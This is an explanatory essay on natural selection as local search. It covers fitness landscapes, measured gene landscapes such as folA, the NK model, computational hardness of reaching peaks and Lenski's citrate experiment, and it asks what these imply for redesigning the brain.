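# Natural Selection as Local Search and the Constraints on Redesigning the Brain

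## How natural selection searches, and what it means to be stuck

Natural selection makes inherited variants more common over generations if they help their carriers reproduce. Over long periods it has produced eyes, immune systems and brains without a plan, by accumulating small changes that each did well enough to last. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure local search. It starts from an existing solution, tries a small change, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats. Local search can improve a design a great deal, but it can also get stuck at one that no small change improves, even though a larger change would. Biologists disagree about how often living things have got stuck in this way. The answer bears on whether the human brain could work better than it does, and whether an engineer who could change many parts at once could improve it.

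### Variation, selection and luck

A genotype is an organism's whole set of genes, and a mutation is a change in that set, usually caused by an error in copying DNA. Mutations happen whether or not they would be useful. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or genotype in a given environment. A genotype that leaves on average 101 offspring for every 100 its rivals leave has a relative fitness of 1.01, and its share of the population tends to grow.

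A beneficial mutation tends to spread, but chance can eliminate it. Its first carrier may drown young, for example. Biologists call random changes in the frequency of variants genetic drift. Even in a large population, drift eliminates a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent about 98 times in 100, nearly always while only a handful of individuals carry it. In a small population, drift can also spread a mildly harmful mutation until every member has it.

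Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can bring together in one descendant two mutations that arose in different ancestors. Muller (1932) called sex a luxury, since life can go on without it, but thought that sexless lineages would eventually lose to sexual ones because they evolve more slowly. Gene duplication is an accident that leaves a cell with two copies of a stretch of DNA. One copy can then change while the other keeps the original function. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, François Jacob (1977) suggested that a large part of the genome of complex organisms might descend in this way from a few ancestral genes.

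None of these processes involves foresight. If a mutation would be valuable only in combination with another that arises a thousand generations from now, that future value doesn't give its current carriers more offspring. If the mutation lowers their fitness now, it becomes rarer.

### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the standard picture of this problem in 1932. Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, traces the picture to Wright's mentor, E. M. East, who feared that biologists at a coming congress would not follow Wright's mathematics. Wright imagined all possible genotypes side by side, with those one mutation apart as neighbours, and gave each a height according to its fitness. This map is called a fitness landscape. A series of single mutations that each raise fitness is an adaptive walk. The walk ends at a local peak, a genotype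 fitter than all its neighbours but not necessarily the fittest of all.

Two genes are enough to trap a walk. Let each gene have an old version (a, b) and a new one (A, B), with these invented fitness values:

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 |
| Ab | 0.97 |
| aB | 0.98 |
| AB | 1.05 |

A population in which everyone is ab is on a local peak. Both routes to AB, the best genotype, cross a fitness valley, a set of less fit intermediates between two peaks. The valley is caused by epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Here A lowers fitness by 3 per cent alongside b but raises it by about 7 per cent alongside B.

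To estimate how long the population would wait for both mutations, suppose that it reproduces asexually and that each mutation occurs in one birth in a hundred million. Both occur together in one birth in ten thousand trillion. A double mutant is more likely to descend from one of the few individuals who already carry one of the mutations. New mutations add to this group and selection removes its members, and the two balance when single mutants make up about one in 1.2 million of the population. One of their offspring then gains the missing mutation about once in 120 trillion births. A population of ten thousand would therefore produce one double mutant in twelve billion generations. A billion bacteria would produce one every 120,000 generations, though about nine in ten of these would still die out by chance. Larger changes don't generally solve the problem because, as the English geneticist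 Ronald Fisher argued from a geometrical model, the bigger a random change is, the more likely it is to do harm.

Sex does not reliably help either. It can combine A and B from different parents, but it also separates them. If the two genes lie on different chromosomes, a rare AB individual with an ab partner passes the intact pair to a quarter of the offspring instead of half, and a 5 per cent advantage cannot make up for that. A rare pair can spread only if recombination splits it in fewer than about one case in twenty.

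Wright thought drift could free a stuck population. Gavrilets notes in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity* that biologists once called drift the "Sewall Wright effect". In a population of twenty, the Ab mutation is about half as likely to spread to everyone as a mutation with no effect; in a population of ten thousand, it has almost no chance. Wright therefore proposed that many species consist of small, partly separate groups, that drift occasionally takes one group across a valley, and that the group which reaches a higher peak spreads its genes to the rest by migration. According to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, this "shifting balance" theory fed a lifelong and sometimes bitter quarrel between Wright and Fisher. More than seventy years after Wright proposed the theory, Pigliucci judged that biologists had still not settled how likely the process is.

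Wright and Fisher disagreed partly about how many peaks the landscape has. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape* (2012) explains that Wright expected a great many because of epistasis, meaning that genes that do well in one combination are likely to do badly in another. Fisher guessed in a 1931 letter that true peaks are very rare, as Krug and Oros discuss in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023). A landscape has a separate direction for every possible mutation, so a spot that looks like a summit in two dimensions may have a way up in another. According to Pigliucci, even Wright's cautious figures called for about 9,000 dimensions, far more than a drawing of hills can show.

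A rough calculation shows that having many dimensions does not by itself eliminate local peaks. With twenty genes, two versions of each, and a random fitness for every genotype, each genotype has twenty neighbours and a one in 21 chance of being fitter than all of them. About 50,000 of the million or so genotypes are therefore local peaks. Krug and Oros also give the average number of direct routes on which every step improves fitness. For two genotypes *ℓ* mutations apart, it is *ℓβ*^(*ℓ*−1), where *β* is the share of all genotypes whose fitness lies between theirs. Twenty mutations can occur in 2.4 million trillion different orders, but between a genotype of middling fitness and the best one (*β* = 0.5), the expected number of orders in which every step improves fitness is 0.00004. Detours, on which a mutation appears and later reverses, are far more numerous and lead to many genotypes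 that the direct routes do not reach. Real landscapes are also smoother than random ones, because similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness. How rugged they are has to be measured, and biologists have begun to do this for single genes.

### What an embryo can vary

A fitness landscape includes every possible genotype, but selection acts on bodies, which have to develop from embryos. A developmental constraint is a bias or limit on the variants that development can produce. The classic definition comes from a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith and colleagues, which Amundson recommends as an influential introduction. A four-legged vertebrate with a separate pair of wings might do very well, but selection cannot favour one if no working version is ever born. Vertebrate embryos grow two pairs of limbs, and the wings of birds and bats are modified forelegs.

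Physical limits, by contrast, hold for every design, whether it evolved or was engineered. The wave nature of light limits the detail that an eye or a camera of a given width can resolve. Thicker bones involve a trade-off, since they break less easily but take more energy to carry. A species that has reached the best balance between such needs is not stuck, and anyone who mistakes the trade-off for a constraint will improve one trait but make another worse. An engineer may, however, escape a developmental constraint by assembling something instead of growing it from an egg.

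Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, argues that biologists coined the term "constraint" to oppose the view that selection can do anything, and that the term misdescribes the role of development in evolution. It does suggest that development trims a full range of existing variants, when development produces the variants. Selection is still limited, though, because no species can produce every conceivable kind of variation, as Wagner (2011) observes, and a variant that never arises cannot spread.

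### Jacob's tinkerer

Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes some workable object out of string, scraps of wood and old cardboard. An engineer, by contrast, works from a plan, with materials and machines made for the task, and a good one comes close to the best that the technology of the time allows. Jacob's example of tinkering was the lung. According to the account he took from the biologist Ernst Mayr, certain freshwater fish in stagnant pools began to swallow air and absorb oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. A larger surface absorbed more, so pouches in the wall gave an advantage, and these gradually enlarged into lungs, with each stage useful to the fish that had it.

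Jacob's last example was the human brain, in which a new neocortex (the outer sheet that handles much of perception and thought) came to dominate older structures that control emotion and bodily drives. He compared the result to a jet engine on an old horse cart. The comparison relied on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's model of the brain as new layers over old ones. Comparative anatomists have since largely abandoned that model, so the comparison is poor evidence about how well the brain works.

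According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, Darwin had used the same comparison to describe how evolution proceeds, and Jacob tied it to imperfection. These are separate claims, because a lung made from a piece of gullet may still be a very good lung. One cannot tell from a part's history how far it falls short.

### Why have we not already evolved that way?

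In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) proposed asking of every supposed human enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

Natural selection can work well and still not produce a change that people would now consider an improvement. Circumstances may have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a much greater burden for hunter-gatherers than it is for people with plenty of food. People may also want something other than fitness, as users of contraception do. The other explanations involve limits on what evolution can do, which Bostrom and Sandberg divide into fundamental inability, entrapment in a local optimum, and lag.

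Fundamental inability means that living chemistry cannot make a trait, even one that would be useful. Diamond tooth enamel might be an advantage, but adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel.

Lag means that a better variant has had too little time to arise or spread. Selection for digesting milk in adulthood began in some human populations within the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35 per cent of the world's adults can do it. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent. It needs 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and grow by a factor of 1.001 each generation,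 so they become even after about ln(9,999)/0.001, or 9,200, generations. The paper calls the mutation recessive, but the figure fits one that already helps in a single copy. A truly recessive mutation, which helps only those who inherit it from both parents, would need about ten million generations.

Bostrom and Sandberg use "entrapment" for Wright's problem, but also for cases that don't involve valleys, such as the sickle-cell gene variant. One copy of the variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. When both parents have one copy, a quarter of their children on average get two, so no population can consist only of people with the best genotype. The obstacle is the way genes are inherited, and a series of small steps around a valley would not remove it.

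### The appendix as a warning

Their main example of evolution getting stuck was the human appendix, a narrow, closed-ended tube attached to the caecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine. The appendix easily becomes infected, and the infection can kill without surgery, so people would have been fitter without the organ. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so natural selection preserves the organ because every step towards losing it lowers fitness.

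This argument requires that having no appendix was the higher peak, and later work on other mammals makes that doubtful. *Comparative anatomy and phylogenetic distribution* (2009), an early survey, put the number of separate origins of the appendix at two or more. In *Multiple independent appearances of the cecal appendix in mammalian evolution* (2013), Smith, Parker and colleagues placed 361 species on the mammalian family tree and counted at least 32 gains of an appendix and fewer than seven losses. The group later enlarged the sample to 533 species and, according to The Evolution and Medicine Review, found 29 to 41 gains and at most 12 losses.

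The repeated gains do not fit the trap story, because each began in a lineage without an appendix, supposedly the better condition, and ended with one. Rare losses alone would fit it, since an organ that cannot safely shrink should persist. Smith and colleagues concluded that the appendix either raises fitness or is closely tied to another trait that does. The second possibility is plausible because Smith, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *Morphological evolution of the mammalian cecum and cecal appendix*, found signs that the appendix and the caecum evolve as a unit. Selection on the caecum could then also produce an appendix. *Evolution of the appendix?* (2009), a Panda's Thumb blog post on the early survey, had already objected that anatomy alone cannot settle such questions.

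One hypothesis is that the appendix is a refuge from which useful bacteria recolonise the gut after diarrhoea. Collard, Bardin and colleagues (2023), in *Correlation between the presence of a cecal appendix and reduced diarrhea severity*, tested this using veterinary records of 45 primate species in a French zoo. Species with an appendix were far less likely to suffer severe diarrhoea, MDedge reports, but species differ in many other ways, so the correlation is only suggestive. It is also uncertain how much harm the appendix did to human ancestors. The anatomist Arthur Keith argued in 1912 that appendicitis results from industrial ways of living, and if so, the harm may have been small. Changed circumstances would then explain why an organ that was useful where diarrhoea often killed is mostly a liability where water is clean. Nobody has measured whether the benefits outweighed the harm for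 those ancestors. By 2021 Bostrom and colleagues had added the words "If this story is correct" to their example.

The case for a defect failed at the point that had seemed too obvious to check. A charge of bad design against an eye, a nerve or a cortex has to survive four questions:

1. Is a better design known, from another species or from a worked-out model?
2. What blocks it: a fitness valley, a developmental constraint, lack of time, or something else?
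3. What does the shortfall cost, in energy, speed, injury or lost offspring?
4. Would an engineer face the same block? Someone who can make several changes at once can cross a valley, but physics binds engineers too, and so at times does the expense of replacing what everybody already uses.

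## A bacterial gene whose fitness landscape has been measured

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* cannot grow without an enzyme called dihydrofolate reductase, which it needs to make DNA. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks this enzyme, and some mutations in *folA*, the gene that encodes it, make the bacteria resistant. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues used this gene to test Wright's fear that populations get stuck on low peaks in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They measured the fitness of nearly every possible version of a short piece of the gene. Most earlier experiments had covered fewer than a thousand genotypes, or had sampled many around the natural sequence and left gaps elsewhere. When a genotype is missing, researchers can overlook an uphill route or mistake a neighbouring genotype for a peak.

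### Editing nine letters of DNA

The piece is nine DNA letters long and encodes three neighbouring amino acids (numbers 26 to 28) in the pocket where the enzyme carries out its reaction. Four possible letters at each position give 4⁹, or 262,144, genotypes. The team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to write random letters at all nine positions in the chromosomes of living bacteria. Most of the new enzymes did not work, and bacteria that depended on them could not have grown. So before editing, the team gave the bacteria a spare gene for an unrelated enzyme that does the same job. The researchers could switch this gene on during editing and leave it off during the test. They also chose a strain with faulty DNA repair, because normal repair made the editing less efficient.

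They then grew the mixed population for 14 hours in six parallel cultures, with enough trimethoprim to slow growth but not stop it, and sequenced the DNA before and after. Genotypes that grew faster made up a larger share at the end. These changes in share gave fitness values for 261,382 genotypes, or 99.7 per cent of the total. When the team grew 30 of the variants separately, the growth rates had a correlation of 0.993 with these values. However, the method often missed fitness differences below 5 per cent.

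About 93 per cent of the genotypes were as unfit as those with a premature stop signal in the gene, which prevents a complete enzyme from being made. Only 18,029 produced a working enzyme. The team kept these, added the nonworking genotypes one mutation away from a working one, and analysed the largest connected set, of 135,178 genotypes.

### Where the simulated populations ended up

This connected part of the landscape has 514 local peaks, of which 408 are less fit than the ordinary gene and 74 are high. All of the high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at position 27. If populations were equally likely to end on any peak, about 14 per cent would end on a high one. In a million simulated adaptive walks from random starting points, 76.5 per cent did, and they needed only 5.6 mutations on average. The team also ran slower simulations in which individual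 bacteria competed, and 73.1 per cent of those populations reached a high peak, half of them within about 4,900 generations.

Walks reached high peaks so often because uphill routes led to them from most of the landscape. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of genotypes from which a walk can reach it. The median high peak had a basin of 93,597 genotypes, or 69 per cent of the landscape, while the median low peak had a basin of 28. The landscape does have valleys. In 12.5 per cent of cases, two mutations showed reciprocal sign epistasis, which means that each determines whether the other is beneficial or harmful. But the shortest uphill route to a high peak was on average less than one mutation longer than the most direct route. Most walks began by acquiring aspartate or glutamate at position 27, a large gain in fitness that put them among the high peaks. Chance largely determined which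 high peak they reached, and a thousand walks from the same starting genotype ended on about 30 different ones on average.

The ordinary *folA* gene is not on a fitness peak when the drug trimethoprim is present. It already has aspartate at position 27, but the lowest peak with that amino acid is more than twice as fit as the ordinary gene. This is not evidence of a trap, because trimethoprim is synthetic and the gene evolved without it.

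### Other landscapes, other answers

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, asked whether *folA* is typical. They first repeated the simulation, and 76.4 per cent of walks ended on the highest 14 per cent of peaks. They then used all 261,382 genotypes, including the broken enzymes with no working neighbour, and found 4,055 peaks. On this landscape, 69.1 per cent of walks ended on the highest 14 per cent.

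The two percentages measure different things. A broken enzyme with a working neighbour cannot be a peak, so all 514 peaks in the connected part are working enzymes. Nearly all of the 3,541 extra peaks must therefore be broken enzymes surrounded by broken enzymes, and many are probably measurement noise among enzymes of similar fitness. The highest 14 per cent of 4,055 peaks is 567 peaks, enough to include every working one. So 69.1 per cent is roughly the share of walks that ended on any working enzyme, good or bad.

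Li and Zhang also analysed five landscapes that other groups had measured, including those of a yeast RNA gene, the coronavirus spike protein and a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone. Most of these experiments measured a property such as brightness or binding strength, which may not match fitness well. The share of walks that ended on the highest 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 per cent to 96.9 per cent. The lowest share, for the fluorescent protein, was not much above the 25 per cent or so found on entirely random landscapes.

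Ruggedness was the main cause of the variation. When Li and Zhang randomly shuffled the fitness values of the working *folA* genotypes, they got about three times as many peaks as in the real landscape. They found that Papkou and colleagues had miscalculated and thought the two numbers were about equal, which made the success of the walks look surprising. Li and Zhang also found that real landscapes were generally no easier to climb than artificial ones of the same size and similar ruggedness. Evolution did well on *folA* because its landscape is fairly smooth, and there is no sign that biological landscapes in general are unusually easy to climb.

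Gene regulation looks much harder. Bacteria turn genes up and down with proteins called regulators, which attach to short stretches of DNA called binding sites. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) varied eight letters of the binding sites for three regulators, CRP, Fis and IHF. They placed each site next to a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so that a regulator attached to the site blocked the gene, and stronger sites made the cells dimmer. They then sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced the sites in each group.

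| Landscape | Genotypes | Peaks | Peaks counted as high | Walks that reached one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *folA*, connected part | 135,178 | 514 | 74 with aspartate or glutamate at position 27 | 76.5% |
| *folA*, full | 261,382 | 4,055 | Highest 14% | 69.1% |
| Fluorescent protein | 8,192 | 75 | Highest 14% | 32.4% |
| CRP binding site | 31,975 | 2,154 | 61 stronger than a natural site | 10% |
| Fis binding site | 43,222 | 2,312 | 172 stronger than a natural site | 15% |
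| IHF binding site | 41,325 | 2,453 | 199 stronger than a natural site | 13% |

Each of the three regulatory landscapes has about as many peaks as a version with its values shuffled at random, but walks on the real landscapes reached a high peak almost three times as often as walks on the shuffled ones. In simulated populations of only a hundred, drift sometimes moved the population off a low peak, and the success rate rose to around 20 per cent, as Wright would have expected.

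These landscapes may be easier to search than they appear, because the team had no reliable data for about 40 per cent of the possible sites. If the data for all of a site's stronger neighbours are missing, the site is wrongly counted as a peak. The standard for success was also high. On a scale where the strongest site scores 1, the natural sites for Fis and IHF score 0.97 and 0.95, so a walk could fail and still end on a strong site. Westmann and colleagues also point out that the strongest regulation is not always the best for the organism.

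### The NK model

Experiments can cover only a few positions at a time, so biologists use mathematical models to study larger landscapes. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the best-known one, the NK model, in 1987. *N* is the number of genes, and *K* is the number of other genes that influence what each gene contributes to fitness. The fitness of a genotype *g* is the average of the contributions, which Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, write in a form equivalent to:

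*F*(*g*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*ᵢ(version of gene *i*; versions of its *K* partners)

The sum runs over all *N* genes. In a full model a computer draws each contribution at random, but this small example uses chosen numbers. It has three genes, each with an old version (0) and a new one (1). With *K* = 0, an old version contributes 0.3 and a new one 0.9, whichever versions the other genes have. With *K* = 1, each gene's contribution also depends on the version of one partner gene. Gene 1's partner is gene 2, gene 2's is gene 3, and gene 3's is gene 1. An old gene contributes 0.6 if its partner is old and 0.3 if its partner is new. A new gene contributes 0.2 if its partner is old and 0.9 if its partner is new.

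In genotype 110, gene 1 is new and has a new partner (0.9), gene 2 is new and has an old partner (0.2), and gene 3 is old and has a new partner (0.3). The average is 0.47. The other genotypes work out as follows:

| Genotypes | Fitness, *K* = 0 | Fitness, *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 111 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With *K* = 0, every new version helps, so any walk reaches 111 in at most three steps. With *K* = 1, both 000 and 111 are peaks, so a population that starts at 000 is stuck there.

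Higher values of *K* generally mean more peaks. When *K* is *N* − 1, every gene depends on all the others, so changing one gene gives every gene a new random contribution to fitness, and the landscape is completely random. Li and Zhang simulated NK landscapes with nine positions and four possible letters at each, the same size as the *folA* landscape. As *K* rose from 0 to 8, the share of walks that reached the highest 14 per cent of peaks fell from 100 per cent to 24.8 per cent. According to Parks and colleagues, the expected number of peaks for a fixed *K* grows exponentially with the number of genes.

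### Ways round a valley

Adding genes can also open new routes. In the two-gene trap of the previous section, a population at ab could not reach the fitter AB without losing fitness on the way. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, shows how a third gene can provide a way round. Suppose that it has versions c and C, that the original trap applies when c is present, and that the genotypes have these invented fitness values:

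abc (1.00) → abC (1.01) → AbC (1.02) → ABC (1.03) → ABc (1.05)

Each step is a single mutation that raises fitness. C spreads first, makes A beneficial, and disappears once A and B are in place. A detour like this needs a gene that interacts with the others in the right way. An organism with thousands of genes has many more chances of having such a gene than an organism with three.

A genotype with more neighbours is also less likely to be a peak. Many mutations leave an organism's traits unchanged. In *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) treat a set of genotypes linked by such mutations as one place, because a population can drift through it without losing fitness. If each trait has a random fitness and a set borders on *e* other traits, the set is a peak with probability 1/(*e* + 1). The same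 rule gave a genotype with twenty neighbours a one in 21 chance on the previous section's random landscape. Peaks that border on more traits are also higher on average. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average height of a peak is 0.91 with nine bordering traits and 0.99 with 99. So a population stuck on a peak in a landscape with many dimensions may have little fitness left to gain.

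Mathematical results for some random landscapes are consistent with this. According to *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, they suggest that complex landscapes have many local peaks but even more saddle points, where some directions lead up and others down. The abundance of saddle points also matters for training neural networks by gradient descent. A population at a saddle point can still improve once the right mutation occurs, but the results suggest that it will probably end up on a local peak that isn't the highest.

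Detours played little part in *folA*, but nine positions allow few of them. Li and Zhang note that real genomes have vastly more variable positions than any landscape they studied, and that peaks unreachable in a few dimensions often become reachable in a great many. They add that the harder problem in such landscapes may be finding a fitter genotype among a huge number of equally fit ones.

### When the climb takes too long

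Wright assumed that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, and that it would be difficult to get from there to a higher one. Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, argues that on some landscapes a population will not reach any peak in the time available.

Computer scientists usually call a task feasible if the number of steps grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes unmanageable. If each mutation is always helpful or always harmful, whatever the other genes are, the landscape has only one peak and a walk takes at most one step per gene. In *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, Kaznatcheev (2020) describes a "winding" landscape that also has only one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, but on which a walk can take exponentially long.

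The construction starts with two genes and a walk of two steps, then adds more genes in pairs. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) explains that each new pair turns a walk of *k* steps into one of 2(*k* + 1). The old genes first take *k* steps to their old peak. The two new genes then change, which reverses which versions of the old genes are beneficial, so the old genes take another *k* steps back to where they started. The length therefore grows from 2 to 6, 14, 30 and so on.

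With six genes, the walk takes 14 steps, although changing just the last two genes would reach the peak in two steps, both of which raise fitness. The population doesn't take this shorter path because, in this model, the fittest available mutant always spreads, and at the start another mutation raises fitness more. With 120 genes, the walk takes about 2.3 billion billion steps. At one step per second, that is 73 billion years, more than five times the age of the universe.

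A luckier population might take the short cut. Other landscapes have no short cut, and every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. Kaznatcheev showed in 2013 that this happens in some NK landscapes with *K* as low as 2. It can also happen when interactions are sparse. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) gives an example in which the genes form a chain of overlapping groups, each with at most four genes, and genes interact only within groups.

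Kaznatcheev's broadest claim is that no feasible process, even one that includes downhill moves, drift, sex or jumps across valleys, can find a local peak on every NK landscape with *K* = 2. Unlike the other results, this one depends on an unproved assumption.

| Landscape | How the population moves | Time needed to reach a peak | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winding, 2*n* genes, one peak | The fittest neighbour always spreads | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps | Proved |
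| Certain others with *n* genes and one peak | Any fitter neighbour is equally likely to spread | Almost always more than any fixed power of *n*, for large *n* | Proved |
| Some NK landscapes, *K* = 2 or more | Any series of beneficial single mutations | Exponential from some starting points | Proved |
| Some NK landscapes, *K* = 2 or more | Any feasible process | More than any fixed power of *n* | Proved only if FP ≠ PLS |

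PLS is a class of problems in which the task is to find a solution that no small change improves. FP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Finding a local peak on an NK landscape is among the hardest problems in PLS, so a fast general method for it would lead to fast methods for every other problem in PLS. The assumption is that no such method exists.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering report that most researchers think a fast method is unlikely, and Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez still treat the question as undecided in *When Is Local Search Both Effective and Efficient?* (2026). A proof that no fast method exists would also prove P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science that is still open. But even if someone found a fast method, the results about uphill walks would still hold.

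It is less clear how much this matters in nature. The proofs show that hard landscapes are possible, but Kaznatcheev explicitly does not claim that they are common. He expects them to be rare among NK landscapes with randomly drawn contributions, though he also argues that biologists chose random draws for convenience, not because real genes behave that way. Some landscapes are provably easy. If the network of gene interactions contains no loops, no uphill walk takes more than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or 7,260 for 120 genes. The length of a climb also depends on how the walk chooses its steps. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez describe landscapes on which a walk that picks any fitter neighbour at random is fast, while one that always picks the fittest can take exponentially long.

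### Stuck, or still improving

If some fitness landscapes are hard, a trait that falls short of the best nearby design may never have reached a peak. It may still be improving, and could continue to improve for longer than the species exists. This differs from the lag that Bostrom and Sandberg describe, in which a particular better variant has not yet had time to arise or spread. On a hard landscape, each improvement can spread quickly and still leave further improvements to be made. Kaznatcheev suggests that biologists describe organisms in such cases as "adapting" rather than "adapted".

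Measuring all of a gene's one-mutation neighbours shows whether the gene is on a peak. Kaznatcheev compares two yeast genes for which other researchers have done part of this work. In a gene for a small RNA molecule 333 letters long, the researchers tested 981 single mutations and found none that raised fitness. In a gene for a transfer RNA, a molecule that helps to build proteins, they tested 207 single mutations, and two clearly raised fitness. The first gene seems to be on a peak, and the second is not. This doesn't show that the second gene's landscape is hard, because the two mutations may be useful only in laboratory flasks, where yeast did not evolve.

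*E. coli* populations in a long-running laboratory experiment were still gaining fitness after more than 50,000 generations in constant conditions. Kaznatcheev takes this as a hint that their fitness landscape may be hard, because the gains shrink slowly, as he predicts for hard landscapes. But slow gains don't rule out an easy landscape, since the populations may have had many small improvements to make.

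If a trait is on a local peak, no single mutation will improve it, so an engineer redesigning the organism has to find several changes that work together. If the trait is still improving, at least one single mutation would help, and the engineer may only need to find that mutation before it spreads by natural selection.

### How far three amino acids can stand for a brain

The *folA* experiment varied three of the roughly 160 amino acids in one enzyme. Papkou and colleagues warn that other positions or another gene could give a different landscape, and the results for the other landscapes support this. Nobody could do the same experiment for a brain. Even if only 300 positions in the human genome affected the brain, with two versions at each, there would be more genotypes than atoms in the observable universe. A bacterial generation can also take well under an hour, and growth in a flask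 is a fair measure of bacterial fitness, whereas the fitness of a human brain depends on whole lives in a changing society.

A brain is not necessarily stuck just because its genes interact and its landscape has many peaks, since *folA* has hundreds of peaks and most walks still ended on high ones. But most walks on the regulatory landscapes ended on low peaks, which is a reason not to assume that evolution has found a nearly ideal brain. The regulatory landscapes may be the closer comparison, because changes in gene regulation play a large part in the evolution of bodies. However, animal regulators differ from bacterial ones, and Westmann and colleagues note that binding sites in organisms with complex cells, the group that includes animals, have much smoother landscapes.

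Population size also matters. *E. coli* has an effective population of more than a hundred million, so a mutation at a given letter of its DNA arises about once in 45 generations. In a breeding population of 10,000, a common estimate for humans during much of prehistory, it arises about once in 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years. Even if the mutation raises fitness by 1 per cent, chance eliminates it nearly every time, so the average wait for one that spreads is roughly five million years, most of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. New mutations could therefore have improved the human brain quickly only where many different mutations would have produced the improvement, or where the advantage was much larger than 1 per cent.

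## How laboratory bacteria gained abilities that no single mutation gives

Some improvements need several mutations, and the first may be useless or harmful on its own. The longest direct record of how a population can get past this problem comes from an experiment that the microbiologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one strain. Every day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, and use up their sugar. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that researchers can later revive. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so each population must produce its own mutations.

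The liquid contains a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate, a salt of citric acid that binds metal ions. Citrate is also a possible food, but *E. coli* normally cannot live on it in air. This inability is so typical that microbiologists use it to help identify the species. The bacterium has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present.

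After about 31,000 generations, some cells in one population began to use citrate when oxygen was present, though very badly at first. By 33,000 generations, their descendants dominated and the population had grown several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) point out in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that none of the other eleven populations had gained the ability after 30 years.

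### Replaying evolution from the freezer

The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had collected. In a study published in 2008, Zachary Blount, then Lenski's doctoral student, tested these explanations with Lenski and Christina Borland by restarting evolution from frozen samples. If one rare mutation was enough, old and recent samples should have produced citrate users equally often.

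Researchers restarted the population from 12 points in its history and tested 40 trillion cells, according to National Geographic's *A new step in evolution* (2008). In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), Blount reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain or 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. The 17 citrate users that appeared all came from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later.

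When *n* trials produce no success, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the original strain probably gains the ability less than once in about 2.8 trillion cell divisions. A shortage of ordinary mutations cannot explain this rarity. The genome has about 4.6 million letters, so about 14 million single-letter changes are possible. By the time of a talk by Lenski (2017), each population had produced billions of mutations, so most of these changes must have occurred many times.

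### The genetic steps

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced the genomes of 29 bacteria from different stages of the experiment. All nine citrate users had at least one extra copy of a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that includes the gene *citT*. This duplication put a copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene. A promoter is a piece of DNA that starts the reading of a gene, and this one works when oxygen is present.

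The new arrangement gave only a weak ability to grow on citrate. When the team built it into a bacterium from the right lineage, the cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing again, and then grew erratically. In the main experiment, they would have had less than a day to do so. Even so, they had a 1 per cent advantage over their unmodified relatives. Later citrate users carried more copies of the arrangement, up to nine in one case. Cells given many copies grew on citrate about as well as bacteria from generation 33,000.

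The same many-copy treatment produced slow, unreliable growth on citrate in the original strain and in bacteria from two other branches of the population. It produced fast growth only in the branch that had evolved citrate use. The value of the arrangement therefore depended on mutations already present, which is called epistasis. In the replays, 8 of 37 tested bacteria from that branch had given rise to citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and his co-workers concluded that at least two earlier mutations had helped citrate use evolve, one before the branches separated and one after.

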